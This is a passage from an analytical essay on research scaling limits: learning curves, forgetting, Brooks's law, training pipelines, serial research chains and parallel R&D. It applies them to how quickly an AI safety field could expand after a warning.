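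Hiring one expert does not solve this because, in their account, an organization's absorptive capacity also depends on how well its members share knowledge, and an expert whom nobody else understands adds little to it. A government could quickly download the published research on AI safety, but without staff able to judge it, the government would not know which results to trust.

Their statistical evidence, however, covers research spending by American manufacturers in different industries. It supports the idea that firms do research partly to learn from others, but it does not measure how much more slowly late starters learn. Fariborzi and colleagues, on the other hand, describe research on the "learning advantages of newness", according to which young firms adapt quickly because they have no entrenched routines. A new safety organization might similarly avoid habits that suited older AI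 systems, though it would still need enough knowledge to see which habits to avoid.

Prior knowledge also limits how much expansion an organization can manage at once. Vermeulen and Barkema, in *Pace, rhythm, and scope*, argued that a firm has a limited capacity to absorb new foreign subsidiaries, and hypothesized that both fast and irregular expansion reduce the benefit. If they are right, an organization would learn less from a safety budget that jumps after each incident and then stagnates than from the same money spent evenly.

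### Organizations forget

In *Learning and Forgetting*, C. Lanier Benkard (2000) measured how fast an organization loses know-how it stops using, based on the labour Lockheed needed to build each L-1011 TriStar airliner. In a standard learning curve, the labour per aircraft depends only on how many the firm has built so far, so it can only fall. At Lockheed it rose after production slowed in the 1970s.

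Benkard explained this with a leak like the one in the accumulation formula. In simplified form:

E(next month) = 0.96 × E(this month) + aircraft built this month

Here E is the stock of useful experience, and the factor of 0.96 corresponds roughly to his estimate that about 61 percent of experience survives a year. At one aircraft a month, E can never exceed 25 aircraft. If production stops, half the experience is gone in about 17 months. He also found that experience with one version of the aircraft carried over only partly to the next.

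Estimates of forgetting vary widely with the data. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, estimated that American shipyards in the Second World War lost about a quarter of their know-how every month. Peter Thompson studied the same shipyards with better data in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (2007) and put the loss at around 4 to 6 percent a month, close to Benkard's figure.

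A slower pace improves learning only up to a point, because forgetting counteracts the spacing effect. A clinic that treats very few patients has plenty of time to reflect on each one, but its staff may have forgotten much of what they learned by the time the next arrives.

### Waiting for results

Learning from experience requires knowing how things turned out, and in IVF that takes months. A clinic that changes its technique and judges the change by live births has to wait about nine months after treating a patient. In that time, a clinic that treats 400 patients a year will have treated 300, and one that treats 1,200 a year will have treated 900. The larger clinic treats more patients before it sees any results, which may be another reason why clinics learn less from experience when they grow rapidly. Costa and colleagues include this kind of delay in their simulation as the cycle time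 of the process.

As in the formula for a schedule with a fixed part, a larger budget shortens only some of the wait. If n is the number of patients needed to judge a technique, r the number treated per year and L the time until the outcome is known, the total delay is

D = n/r + L

At 400 treatments a year and with a nine-month wait for each result, the clinic needs 15 months to treat 200 patients and learn all their results. Tripling the rate of treatment shortens this only to 11 months. If each change in technique depends on the result of the last, a three-year programme has time for at most four rounds of changes and an 18-month programme for two, whatever their budgets.

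Official statistics take longer still. According to the *Quality and methodology report* from HFEA, the regulator of British fertility clinics, its data have a two-year delay, including 12 months for births to happen and for clinics to report them. A clinic knows its own results sooner but has to wait to compare them with those of the rest of the country. Better reporting systems could shorten the administrative part of that delay.

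Money can also buy an earlier signal in place of the final outcome. The genetic testing that American chains introduced gives doctors some information about an embryo before they transfer it. The test is useful only as far as it predicts a live birth, and researchers can check that only by waiting for births.

AI safety has both kinds of feedback. Testers can find out within hours or days whether a model can carry out a particular cyberattack, so more staff and computing power would speed up that learning considerably. But they cannot observe whether a training method that makes today's model behave well will also work on a much more capable one until the more capable model exists. Building it sooner would bring the answer sooner, but would also leave the testers less time to prepare for it.

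## How new staff use up the time of experienced staff

Money spent on expertise mostly pays for people, and new staff learn the work from experienced colleagues, who get less of their own work done while they teach. Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, thought this was one reason late projects are so hard to rescue. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he stated what programmers now call Brooks's law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." He admitted that this outrageously oversimplified his argument.

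Brooks criticized the man-month, the unit in which managers estimated the size of a job. A job of twelve man-months could seemingly be done by three people in four months or by twelve people in one. Brooks agreed that cost is the number of people multiplied by the number of months, but he denied that progress is. People and months are interchangeable only in work like picking cotton, which people can divide up without talking to each other. Software differs for three reasons.

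One demand on experienced staff is training newcomers in the technology, the goals, the overall strategy and the plan of work. The time this takes grows in proportion to the number of newcomers.

Another is communication. If every member of a team of n people has to coordinate with every other, the number of pairs is

n(n − 1) / 2

A team of ten contains 45 pairs of people and a team of twenty contains 190, so if every pair has to coordinate, doubling the team more than quadruples the coordination. Suppose, for illustration, that each pair uses up 2 percent of one person's working time. Ten people then do the work of 9.1, twenty do the work of 16.2, and fifty do the work of 25.5. Beyond about fifty, each additional person lowers the team's total output.

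The formula gives the worst case, because not everybody has to talk to everybody else. If twenty people work in four teams of five, and one leader from each team talks to the other leaders, only 46 pairs need to talk. How far a manager can divide people up like this depends on the design of the product. On OS/360, every programmer received the complete project workbook, which grew to more than 10,000 pages. The computer scientist David Parnas had argued that programmers work best when they do not need to know how each other's parts work inside. Brooks called this a recipe for disaster in 1975 but conceded in *The Mythical Man-Month After 20 Years* (1995) that Parnas had been right.

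The third reason is that some tasks cannot be divided among people. Brooks's example is pregnancy, which takes nine months however many women are assigned to it, and he thought much of debugging was similar. He allotted a third of a schedule to planning, a sixth to writing code and half to testing, so even an unlimited number of coders could save at most a sixth of the time.

### A late project, worked through

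Brooks illustrated the law with a manager who estimates a task at 12 man-months and assigns three people to it for four months. The team reaches its first milestone after two months instead of one. If only that first part was underestimated, 9 man-months of work remain. Finishing it in the remaining two months would take four and a half people, so the manager adds two to the original three.

One of the experienced people spends the third month training the two newcomers, so only two people make progress. At the end of that month, 7 man-months of work remain, which the five trained people finish in another 1.4 months. The project finishes after 4.4 months, while the original three would have finished after five.

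If training is the only loss counted, adding the two newcomers still finishes the project a little over half a month earlier, but the manager pays for 18 man-months of labour instead of 15, which is 20 percent more. Brooks concluded that the product would be "just as late" only because he included two further losses. The team has to divide the work again among five people, which wastes some of what it has already done, and it needs more time for testing. He put no figure on these losses, which would have to total 3 man-months to cancel the time saved.

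Brooks also considered the case in which the whole estimate was too low, so that 18 man-months remain and the manager adds six people. He left the calculation to the reader but predicted a later and poorer product. If one person trains all six, the project finishes after about 4.8 months, compared with eight if nobody is added. Adding the six people would delay the project only if dividing the work again and extra testing wasted more than 29 man-months, which is more than the whole task needed.

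A general rule follows from this arithmetic. Let R be the number of months the present team would need to finish alone, k the number of newcomers, r their ramp-up in months, u the number of experienced people who stop work to train them, and L the man-months lost to dividing the work again and extra testing. Adding people shortens the project if

kR > r(k + u) + L

The left side is the labour the newcomers add, and the right side is the labour the team loses by adding them. In the first example, with L at zero, the newcomers help if the project has more than a month and a half left. Brooks's law therefore holds only near the end of a project, and how near depends mostly on the length of ramp-up.

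### Later than what?

McConnell (1999), in *Brooks' Law Repealed?*, argues that managers apply the law far too early. He describes a team that admits in month 11 of a 12-month project that it will miss the date. The manager adds two people and promises delivery in month 14. The software isn't ready by then, and the developers blame the manager for violating Brooks's law. The team finally releases it in month 16 with features missing. But nobody knows when the project would have finished without the newcomers. According to a survey that McConnell cites, the average business software project overran its schedule by 120 percent, so the promised date was probably unrealistic whoever was on the team.

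Late projects are also usually much later than their managers believe. A team that thinks it has three weeks left will refuse help, because three weeks is too short for anyone new to become useful. By the rule above, with the numbers from Brooks's first example, refusing is right if the team really has three weeks left, but wrong if it has six months.

McConnell's third objection is that Brooks allows too much time for training. He wrote that three people could not have done enough in two months for newcomers to need a whole month to learn it, and he called Brooks's figure "absurdly conservative". He may well be right about a program that is two months old, but he offers no measurements of how long newcomers take to become productive, and his objection is weaker for work that takes years to learn. He also grants that every project reaches a point after which adding staff does harm, so he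 and Brooks disagree mainly about how early that point comes.

Simulation lets a researcher run the same project twice with different staffing. In *The dynamics of software project staffing*, Abdel-Hamid (1989) modelled the whole development process, reproduced the staffing of an actual project, and then tested how far people and months could replace each other. In their 1991 book *Software Project Dynamics*, he and Stuart Madnick concluded that adding people to a late project always makes it more costly but does not always make it later. In another simulation study, *A Study of Staff Turnover, Acquisition, and Assimilation*, Abdel-Hamid found that differences in how quickly staff leave, are replaced and learn the work could raise cost and duration by as much as 40 to 60 percent. Such results depend on the learning speeds that the modeller assumes, so they are better evidence of how the mechanism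 can work than of how large it is in practice.

The computer scientist Bertrand Meyer went further than McConnell. In a post for Communications of the ACM, he argued that Brooks's law describes only bad management, since a competent manager who adds people also reorganizes the work. He almost defines a good manager as one to whom the law does not apply. Under that definition, a late project that still fails after adding people could not count against his view, because the failure would prove the manager incompetent. Even if he is right, good managers would then be in short supply instead of programmers, and they also need years to develop.

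### The 25 percent limit

Brooks's law concerns people who join a project partway through. A manager who plans for a large team from the start faces a different limit, which Meyer thinks should replace the law. Meyer's *A theorem of software engineering* starts from the nominal schedule, the duration that the usual methods of estimating cost give as the best for a project of a given size. Spending more money on more people can shorten this schedule, but never by more than about 25 percent.

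The limit goes back to Barry Boehm's study of 63 software projects. Anderson (2000), in lecture notes on Brooks's book, gives Boehm's formula for the best schedule:

T = 2.5 × (man-months)^(1/3)

Here T is in months. A project of 1,000 man-months should take 25 months with an average of 40 people. Boehm found that hardly any project finished in less than three quarters of the calculated time, about 19 months in this case, however many people worked on it. In the schedule formula with a fixed part, it is as if F were three quarters of the calculated time.

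If the formula holds for a task as small as the one in Brooks's example, the four-month plan was too short from the beginning. The nominal schedule for 12 man-months is 5.7 months, and the shortest possible one is 4.3. Once the first part turned out to be larger than expected, the whole task needed 15 man-months, for which the shortest schedule is 4.6 months. The original three people would have finished in five months, so new staff could have saved less than two weeks.

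Meyer bases his account on a 2006 book by McConnell that compares several published studies and cost models. He reports that they all agree on the limit but differ on how much it costs to reach it, and on whether a smaller team that takes longer than the nominal schedule saves or wastes money. Economists have likewise disagreed about the slow side of the time-cost curve.

Meyer calls 25 percent "a kind of universal constant", which is stronger than the evidence allows. Some of the curves come from estimation models rather than independent observations, and if "hardly any" of 63 projects beat the limit, a few did. Few managers may have tried to go faster, and those who tried and failed may have cut features until the project looked smaller. The limit also applies only to a product of fixed size. A manager can always finish sooner by delivering less, and Brooks thought this was the only feasible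 choice when delay is very expensive.

### What larger teams achieve

QSM, which sells software estimation tools, has compared heavily staffed projects in its database with ordinary ones. Two of its employees reported the results in Project Times' *Adding Manpower to a Late Software Project Makes it Later*. Below 100,000 lines of code, projects with very large teams finished in average time or slightly faster. Above that size, the advantage disappeared. Larger teams also produced more defects, and they cost three times the average for a system of 50,000 lines and almost eight times the average for one of a million.

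The article is inconsistent about Brooks's law. At one point it says that adding staff to a late project makes it later, but its conclusion says the effect is hard to tell. The data cannot settle the question, because they compare large teams with normal ones and do not show when people joined. Some teams may also have been large because the project was difficult or already in trouble, which would make large teams look more harmful than they are. QSM also has a commercial reason to tell managers that good estimates matter more than extra people. Still, the reported difference in cost is so large that these problems are unlikely to explain all of it.

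Open-source software allows a more transparent test, because anyone can inspect who changed which code and when. In *Big Data = Big Insights?*, Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022) studied 201 projects on GitHub, a website where programmers develop code together, with teams of two to more than 1,700 people. Among projects with similar patterns of collaboration, a team twice as large had 22 to 30 percent lower output per member, so its total output was about 1.4 to 1.56 times the smaller team's.

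In the accumulation formula, where progress is spending raised to the power a, these results correspond to an a between about 0.49 and 0.64. Halving the time would then take roughly three to four times as many people. These results come from comparing different projects, though, not from following one project as it grew. They include all code changes, useful or not, and count every occasional contributor as a team member, which lowers average output per person in big projects. Among small teams, output per member varied by a factor of about 10,000, so team size is a poor predictor of how fast a particular project will go.

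Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025), in *Oops!... I did it again*, repeated the main analysis on ten projects, extracting the data with each of four software tools. Larger teams had lower output per member with all four, but the size of the effect depended heavily on the measure of output. Their estimates imply that doubling a team reduces the number of commits (saved sets of changes) per member by about 30 percent, and changes in the number of functions per member by almost half. By the second measure, a team twice as large produces hardly any more in total.

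Other researchers have found the opposite. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016) argues that output in open-source projects grows faster than the team. The disagreement may come from sampling, since one side studied popular projects with more than 50 active developers while the other drew projects at random, which yields mostly small ones. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) describes a study by Murić and colleagues of projects with fewer than 20 contributors, in which output grew faster than team size, but the effect weakened once a team had more than ten members. Productivity was also higher when a few developers did most of the work and others helped occasionally.

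Gote and colleagues think that careless selection of projects explains some of the positive results. Of the 125 million repositories (project folders) in their source, only 1.4 percent were original, collaborative projects of a reasonable length. Their own data gave some support to a best team size of 7 or 19 on two of eight measures, but that support disappeared when they accounted for collaboration patterns. Adding a third or fourth person may well make everyone more productive, but adding a hundredth probably does not.

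A weaker version of Brooks's law still holds. Adding people to a late project makes it more expensive and slows it down until the new people finish their ramp-up. The project finishes later only if the time left is short compared with the ramp-up, or if the remaining work cannot be divided among more people. A government with five years to prepare has no reason to fear that adding people will delay it, but it should expect each additional person to add less than the one before.

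### From one project to a whole organization

The economist Edith Penrose described a similar limit for firms in *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959). A firm's managers can work as a team because they have worked together and know each other's judgement and how the firm gets things done. The firm can hire able managers from outside, but they have no experience of working in this group, and they can gain it only by working alongside the people who have it.

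The experienced staff who train newcomers also have to plan the expansion and keep the existing business running. Their number and their time therefore limit how much the firm can grow in any one period, even if it has plenty of money and customers. Economists call this limit the Penrose effect. It restricts how fast a firm can grow, not how large it can become, because newcomers who have settled in can help absorb the next group, and managers have time to spare again once an expansion becomes routine.

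Brooks reported seeing companies move about half a dozen projects from one laboratory to another, none of them successfully. The new team in effect started over, although it had good documents, some well-advanced designs and even some members of the old team. Brooks blamed the breaking up of the old team, which fits Penrose's account of shared experience. He was recalling only a few cases and did not say how he judged success. But these cases suggest that part of an organization's capability is not in its documents or in any single employee, so acquiring documents and hiring individuals does not transfer it.

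Experienced managers have also guessed how fast a project can grow. In the *Notes and References* to his book, Brooks cites V. A. Vyssotsky of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who estimated that a large project can sustain a 30 percent increase in staff a year. Faster growth strains the informal ties through which people find out what is happening. Brooks also cites F. J. Corbató of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who warned that a long project will lose 20 percent of its staff a year. At those rates, a project with 100 people has to hire and train about 50 in a year to reach 130. Neither man claimed to have measured a limit, and both were speaking of large software projects decades ago.

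If the Penrose effect holds, firms that grow quickly in one period should grow more slowly in the next, because the first expansion used up their managers' time. *Organic and Acquisitive Growth* (Lockett, Wiklund, Davidsson and Girma, 2011) tested this directly with data on Swedish firms. Firms that had grown by hiring tended to hire less afterwards, whereas earlier growth by buying other companies was associated with faster hiring later.

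The first result may have a simpler explanation. A firm that hires many people in one year because of an unusually large contract would probably hire fewer the next year even if its managers had time to spare. The second result fits Penrose's theory better, since a firm that buys another also gets a group of managers who are used to working together.

The test does not give a maximum growth rate, and there may be no single rate for all firms. Firms whose staff do routine work, such as delivery companies, can grow far faster than firms whose staff must learn from a few experts. The Penrose effect is therefore most useful as a reason to ask who will train new staff and how many each trainer can take on.

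### How fast a field can train its own experts

The following model is illustrative, and its numbers are assumptions. Suppose that each senior person trains m people at a time, that training takes t years, and that a share p of the trainees stay and become seniors themselves. Every t years, the number of seniors is multiplied by 1 + mp, so the yearly growth rate is

g = (1 + mp)^(1/t) − 1

If each senior trains two people (m = 2) over four years (t = 4) and 80 percent of them stay (p = 0.8), a field with 100 seniors trains 200 people and keeps 160. After four years it has 260 seniors, which is growth of about 27 percent a year. The similarity to Vyssotsky's 30 percent is a coincidence, because his figure was for a project's whole staff and other values of m, t and p would give a different rate.

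The model leaves out seniors who quit. If a fifth of them left every year, as in Corbató's estimate, and colleagues took over their trainees, the field would have only about 201 seniors after four years, and growth would fall to 19 percent.

The budget does not appear in the formula. Extra money can speed up growth only by changing m, t or p:

| Change | Growth per year | Years to grow from 100 seniors to 1,000 |
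|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 9.6 |
| Each senior trains four people (m = 4) | 43% | 6.4 |
| Training takes three years (t = 3) | 38% | 7.2 |
| Every trainee stays (p = 1) | 32% | 8.4 |
| All three changes | 71% | 4.3 |

Spending money on better pay and secure jobs can raise p, but not above 1. Paying trainees to study full time can shorten t, as can recruiting people from neighbouring fields who already know much of the work. Hiring administrators can raise m by freeing up seniors' time. A grant that does none of these things will mostly bid up salaries.

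A field that begins with 50 senior staff instead of 100 reaches any given size about 2.9 years later at the same growth rate. An employer can hire senior staff from another, but this adds none to the field. In AI safety, where mentors are scarce, a shortage of senior staff at the time of a warning is therefore hard to correct afterwards.

Raising m has the largest effect of the three single changes in the table and the clearest drawback. If each trainee takes up 15 percent of a senior's working time, 100 seniors with two trainees each still do 70 person-years of their own work a year, but with four each they do only 40. Over four years, the heavier load reduces the seniors' own research by 120 person-years. The field then has 420 seniors instead of 260, and if they all stopped teaching, the extra 160 would make up the loss in nine months.

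Until almost five years after the start, the field has produced less research by experienced staff than it would have with the lighter training load. If it needed results within three years, the extra training would have reduced them. This estimate is too pessimistic where trainees, such as doctoral students, do useful work of their own. If a trainee's work over the four years averages 15 percent of a senior researcher's, it makes up for the time spent on mentoring.

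Seniors with more trainees have less attention for each. If doubling the number of trainees per senior from 2 to 4 cuts the share who become competent seniors from 0.8 to 0.4, each senior still produces 1.6 new ones, so the field grows no faster despite paying for twice as many trainees. If the weaker trainees become seniors anyway, the people they train may learn less too.

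## Research steps that must follow one another

Even a field with plenty of trained people may not be able to use them all at once. Ten teams can test ten AI models for the same weakness in parallel, but studying why a model failed is serial work, because it cannot start until someone has run the test. Hiring speeds up research only to the extent that there is parallel work for the extra people to do.

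### The longest chain

Suppose a team wants to find out whether a new training method makes an AI model more honest. Designing a test takes three months, training a model with the method takes five, running the test takes one, and working out what the failures mean takes two. That is 11 months of work, but two groups can finish in eight by designing the test during the training. A third group or a faster test design would not shorten this, because the training, the test run and the analysis must follow one another and together take eight months.

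Planners call such a sequence the critical path, and the method that Kelley and Walker described in 1959 takes its name from it. More generally, let W be the total work in person-years, N the number of people, and C the length in years of the longest chain of steps that have to wait for one another. If extra people cannot speed up a single step, the duration T has a lower and an upper limit:

max(W/N, C) ≤ T ≤ W/N + C

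The lower limit holds because N people can do at most N person-years of work in a year and nobody can skip part of the chain. The upper limit holds as long as nobody sits idle while there is a step they could start. Everyone can be busy for at most W/N years before the work runs out. Whenever somebody is idle, every step that is ready to start is already under way, so the longest remaining chain is getting shorter, which can go on for at most C years.

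More money raises N and so shrinks W/N, but it doesn't change C. A project can sometimes shorten the chain in other ways. Scherer mentions starting a later test before the earlier one has yielded all the information useful for it, which saves time but may mean repeating the later test.

Some delays in research have little to do with the science. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* lists approvals for research on people and animals, legal agreements between universities to share data, and peer review, each of which can take months. In an emergency, a government could probably cut much of this waiting at little cost by changing the rules, but it could not shorten the wait for a new idea that way.

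### Four chains of 25 years

In 2022, Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, applied this reasoning to AI alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. In his toy model, alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can divide 900 of these into five-year pieces, so 180 people could do them in five years. More realistically, he thought, it would take 1,800 people ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. The other 100 person-years form four chains that each take at least 25 years.

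Twenty people would need 50 years to do all this, and forty would need 25. Four of the forty would each work on one chain, while each of the other 36 did five of the five-year pieces one after another. Adding more people would not shorten this, so a field of 4,000 would also take 25 years. Each chain is only 2.5 percent of the labour but takes 25 years, so the share of serial work in a budget is a poor guide to how much it delays the result.

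Soares was criticizing researchers who justify helping to make AI more capable by arguing that this also helps alignment. In his model, if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities in all areas, is 26 years away, the field has one year to spare. Bringing AGI forward by two years would then be fatal, even if the field finished all 900 person-years of parallel work as a result.

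Soares said his real view was more complicated than the model, but he expected serial time to be the scarce resource. One reason is that some advances seem to need a researcher who spends years reworking the basic concepts, as Albert Einstein did for gravity and Alexander Grothendieck for algebraic geometry. Another is that fields often grow up around slightly wrong concepts. A new generation then learns the technical tools while still young enough to look for another approach, and replaces the old concepts with better ones. If alignment needs three rounds of this, he argued, five years will not be enough, however important the field has become by then.

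His examples give little support to the 25-year figure. Einstein took about eight years to get from his first idea about gravity to the final equations, so a chain of one person's thinking could be much shorter. The longer figure depends on the argument about generations. A new generation may also be able to arrive faster than it has in the past, since hardly anyone in those fields was paying to speed it up. A funder could look for people with unusual views instead of waiting for them to grow up, although it might not recognize the right ones.

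Soares later added that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that a team with four times as many skilled people takes much longer than a quarter of the time to finish. He observed that a newcomer who is able to set a research direction usually starts a new one instead of speeding up the people already there. This problem is separate from long chains of steps, because it would slow the field down even if every step could begin today. His observation is one person's impression of a small field, in which a few people had strong and very different ideas of what the problem was.

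### Doubts about the chains

Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who worked at OpenAI in 2019, has doubted that safety research is less parallelizable than other AI research. Soares's criticism depends on alignment requiring longer chains of sequential steps than building AGI does. If building AGI also requires long chains, extra people working in parallel on AI capabilities would not bring it much closer, and the alignment field would lose little time.

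For a government that has just received a warning, the comparison matters less than how many years the safety chains will take. Christiano is more optimistic about this than MIRI. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he said that many randomly generated algorithmic problems are impossible. Of the possible ones, many yield to a year of effort, and many of the rest to ten or a hundred years. He thought it rare for a clean problem to resist ten years of work by society and then prove soluble, and he gave factoring large numbers as one of the few that stay hard.

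If a field solves a problem within ten calendar years, no chain of steps in the solution can have taken more than ten years. Christiano's observation is therefore some evidence against chains of 25 years, at least for problems that someone can state clearly. The dispute is partly about whether alignment is such a problem. Christiano allowed that messier problems may need a lot of work, and he put the chance of solving AI safety on paper in advance at one in three or somewhat better.

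He also agreed with Soares that theory is difficult to buy. In the interview that Wiblin and Harris (2019) published as *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message*, he divided alignment work into theory, experiments on human reasoning, and putting ideas into practice with machine learning. He said it was a little hard to put money into theory, but he was keen to add people to the experiments and thought practical work needed money and institutions that could run it. Soares's rule of thumb is that research observing how existing AI systems behave is easier to divide, while research that needs the right concepts is more serial. By that rule, much of METR and Redwood Research's work on the Hugging Face records was parallel.

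Christiano told Wiblin that his picture of alignment had changed enormously in six years. He used to think that an AI system had to understand exactly what humans want over the very long term. By 2019, he thought it might be enough for a system to respect people's short-term preferences, so that they stay in control and can correct it later. If he was right to change his mind, his case is a small example of a basic concept being revised within a few years, without a new generation of researchers. Otherwise, it supports Soares's view that a field can settle on a mistaken concept.

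One reader of Soares's post objected that all his examples came from mathematics and theory, which are unusually serial, and argued that engineering is easier to divide, citing rapid technical progress during wars. Another commenter agreed but replied that alignment was not yet an engineering problem. Once somebody has worked out how to do it in principle, large numbers of engineers can test, improve and apply the method in parallel. On this view, an emergency budget helps very little until the conceptual work is done, but a great deal after that.

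The two stages may be hard to separate. A third reader pointed out that researchers might learn what the serial problems are only from the results of parallel work. Advice to put serial work first would then be of little use to a funder, who couldn't yet identify that work. Broad experiments would be the way to find the first serial problem.

Adding researchers may also help a field even if they don't help each other. A field may depend more on its best idea than on its average one, and more independent attempts raise the expected quality of the best. If the quality of ideas is normally distributed, the best of 10 is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above, so each tenfold increase adds less than the one before.

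The gain is larger when a few results are worth far more than the rest, as seems to be true of inventions. According to Scherer, the most profitable tenth of innovations earned between 48 and 93 percent of all profits in the samples that he and a colleague studied. In his simulations of such a distribution, with 100 possible projects at a time, the average project was worth $7,032, while the best was worth about $335,000 on average. Nobody knows whether alignment ideas are as unequal in value. If they are, researchers who go in different directions could be very useful, even though they do not stack in Soares's sense. A better idea might also need fewer steps, but researchers would still have to take those steps.

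The history of the field could help to decide between these views. Researchers could list the earlier results that each safety method people now rely on needed. If most of those results could have appeared at the same time, the chains of dependent results were short. If each one depended on the last, the length and cause of the gaps between them matter, because a gap in which nobody was working on the problem is not evidence of a serial step. The growth of the field offers another test. If Soares is right about stacking, established researchers should have progressed no faster as new groups joined, and few results should combine the work of several groups.

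The length of the longest chain of steps that must follow one another could determine whether a warning comes early enough. Suppose the work totals 1,000 person-years and the field has 200 people and ten years. If the longest chain takes five years, the work would take at most 1,000/200 + 5 = 10 years, so the field would finish in time. If the longest chain takes 25 years, the field would miss the deadline even with 20,000 people.

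### Stepping on toes

Economists study a related loss in whole economies. A factory that doubles its workers and machines can double its output by doing the same things twice. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Trammell (2026) points out that doubling the inputs to research does not guarantee twice the output, because when two teams make the same discovery, the second copy is worth almost nothing.

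Growth economists call this the "stepping on toes" effect and represent it with an exponent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a model of research on AI, uses the standard form:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, R is the research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how well effort adds up when people work at the same time, and it corresponds to the exponent a in the accumulation formula. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances.

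Solving the equation for a programme with a fixed goal and a steady number of researchers shows that the time needed to get from one level of technology to another is proportional to 1/R^λ. Harder ideas lengthen every schedule by the same factor, so the proportion of time that extra researchers save depends on λ and not on β.

Unfortunately, λ is difficult to estimate from history. When technology grows at a steady rate, the equation implies that

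λ × growth rate of R = β × growth rate of A

Suppose research effort has grown by 4 percent a year and technology by 2 percent. Then β must be twice λ, but λ = 1 and β = 2 fit the data exactly as well as λ = 0.5 and β = 1. Doubling the number of researchers would halve the time to a given goal with the first pair of values, but cut it only to 71 percent of the original with the second. A planner can't tell from long-run trends which pair is correct.

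Modellers therefore often choose a plausible value for the exponent. Tom Davidson's model of how quickly AI could advance uses 0.7, which means that twice as many researchers make progress 1.6 times as fast, and ten times as many make progress five times as fast. The open-source projects that Gote and colleagues studied implied an exponent of about 0.49 to 0.64, but those figures are for people working together on one product, and separate research groups may interfere with each other less. The exponent applies to the number of researchers, not their speed, because someone who thinks twice as fast also completes a chain of dependent steps in half the time, which adding a second person cannot do.

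Scherer illustrates how the loss arises by comparing research projects to darts thrown at a board with 100 cells, where a second dart in the same cell earns nothing. In his simulations, 100 throws produced about 36 duplicates. By the same arithmetic, 50 throws hit about 40 different cells, 100 hit about 63 and 200 hit about 87. Doubling the throws from 50 to 100 multiplies the useful results by 1.6, which happens to match an exponent of 0.7, but doubling them again multiplies the results by only 1.4. An exponent that fits a small field may therefore be too high for the same field after a sudden expansion.

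Some duplication is worth paying for. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* argues that duplication raises the chance that somebody succeeds, but that competing firms can duplicate each other's work more than is useful. In Scherer's dartboard analogy, people who knew which cells others had already hit could cover the board with 100 throws. A shared register of projects would cheaply give safety researchers some of that knowledge, if companies were willing to say what they were working on.

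### A ceiling on useful effort

Like the accumulation formula, the standard equation allows any speed of progress if R is large enough. Trammell considers this implausible and gives the example of a robot factory. No matter how many of today's engineers join the team, the factory won't double its productivity in ten minutes, because the engineers have to find possible improvements, carry them out and test them, probably several times over.

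He proposes that useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the research inputs or the "parallelization technology" that allows people to divide the work, coordinate it and put the results together again. In symbols, with P as the amount of effort that the existing methods can absorb:

useful effort = min(R, P)

Suppose a field has 500 researchers, its methods can employ at most 1,000, and λ is 0.7. Doubling the staff to 1,000 makes progress 1.6 times as fast. In the standard equation, doubling it again to 2,000 would make progress 2.6 times as fast as it was originally, but with the ceiling it stays at 1.6 times.

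To go faster, the field would have to raise P. For the robot factory, this could mean building an accurate simulator of the production line so that engineers can test many changes at once. For safety research, it might mean building shared test environments and tools that let an outside group repeat an experiment quickly, or using AI agents, which may be easier to coordinate than people.

But building such tools is also research, as Trammell notes, and it faces the same limits. Spending on them before a warning is therefore probably worth more than spending on them afterwards. An emergency programme could also waste a lot by hiring people and only then finding out that its methods cannot make use of them.

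Trammell names two obstacles to dividing AI research. The first is that training runs and experiments consist partly of computations that have to wait for earlier ones. With more computing power, researchers can run more experiments at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, can shorten a single sequence of computations. The second is that researchers have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and combine them. Both apply as much to safety experiments on AI models as to work that makes the models more capable.

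Nobody has measured how low the ceiling is. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, and he says economists have barely studied the question. If he is right, a small field such as AI safety may still be well below its ceiling, and hiring would help more than the model first suggests. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time, such as making the training of a small language model more efficient. This would show the group size at which extra agents mostly duplicate work. Because the time is short and fixed, it would also separate the effect of crowding from the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, which long-run trends cannot do. The result would still apply to a problem with a clear score, which much of alignment research lacks.

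### What parallel attempts buy

A funder who does not know which approach will work can deliberately duplicate effort by paying for several and keeping the one that succeeds, as the American atomic bomb programme did in the Second World War. *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* gives three possible benefits: better information for a decision, keeping options open, and insurance against a bad outcome.

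In research for the US Air Force, Richard Nelson found that parallel projects make most sense when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system (*The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, 1959). Alignment theory fits these conditions well, since paying a few people to think for a year costs little, but experiments that require training a very large model fit them badly.

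Nelson's 1961 paper on the subject contains the fighter aircraft example. His assumptions give the following results for up to five prototypes:

| Prototypes built at once | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost if each month of delay costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| 2 | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| 3 | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
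| 4 | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |
| 5 | $103.9 million | 42.3 months | $146.2 million |

From the third prototype on, each one saves time but raises the cost. Nelson found that three prototypes are best if a month is worth a million dollars. If a month is worth more, the best number rises. But no number of prototypes brings the expected time below 40 months, with 20 for the prototype and 20 for developing a good design. These two steps form the longest chain in the example, and parallel attempts only make it more likely that the project takes no longer than the chain.

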